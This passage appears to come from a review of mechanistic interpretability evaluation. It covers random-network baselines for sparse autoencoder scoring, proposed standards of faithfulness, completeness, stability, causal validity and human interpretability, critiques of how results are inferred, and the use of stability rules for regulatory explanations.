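In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended Adebayo's randomization check to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

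In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control condition that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Common measures of how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations also did not clearly separate trained from random models.

A likely reason is that a random network preserves some of the structure in its input. The word "the" still produces similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for "the", and the description "the word 'the'" predicts its activations well. The description is correct even though the network hasn't learned anything, so a high score can't show that an SAE has found the results of training.

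Despite this result, SAEs may still find more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues note that the scores did separate trained from random networks in earlier work on a one-layer model, and that the gap was also larger in their own smaller models. They also measured how many different words activate each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as we would expect if they became more abstract, while in random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few words. Interventions, such as those on Claude's feature for code errors, provide separate evidence. Heap and colleagues recommend always including a random network for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

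### The standards researchers now propose

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed judging every method on five things:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance it assigns to components matches the measured effect of changing them.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour it explains.
- **Stability:** whether the result survives other random seeds, reasonable settings and paraphrases.
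- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and don't affect unrelated behaviour equally.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people predict the network's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

They want researchers to report all five, including failures, and to compare their method with simple alternatives such as random directions, single neurons and probes. This would make it harder to publish only the best examples.

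The measures still need care. For causal validity, Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − (score without the components / normal score)

sufficiency = score with only the components / normal score

If the score is the share of correct answers, h2 in the hand-built network has a necessity of only 0.25, because the network still gets three of the four inputs right without it. Yet the network can't compute exclusive-or without h2.

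Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with what researchers conclude from such results. For example, showing that a component matters doesn't show what it does. They compare this with research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions that depend on its signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does.

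Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation a component performs, then predict what should change when they disturb it and what should stay the same. They also treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test. If the individual parts differ between training runs but the overall algorithm doesn't, the algorithm may be the better level for an explanation.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. Under a rule Mahale proposes, an explanation that a company submits to regulators would be acceptable only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses led to the same statement. The most lenient version requires 80%, but the most common statement about GPT-2 Small reached only 41%. The rule can screen out unstable explanations, but a stable explanation could still be wrong because every analysis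 might share the same mistake.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may have little theoretical basis, and that applying all five standards to a large model could require too many resources. Studies with people are particularly slow. An explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may also be useless to a doctor.
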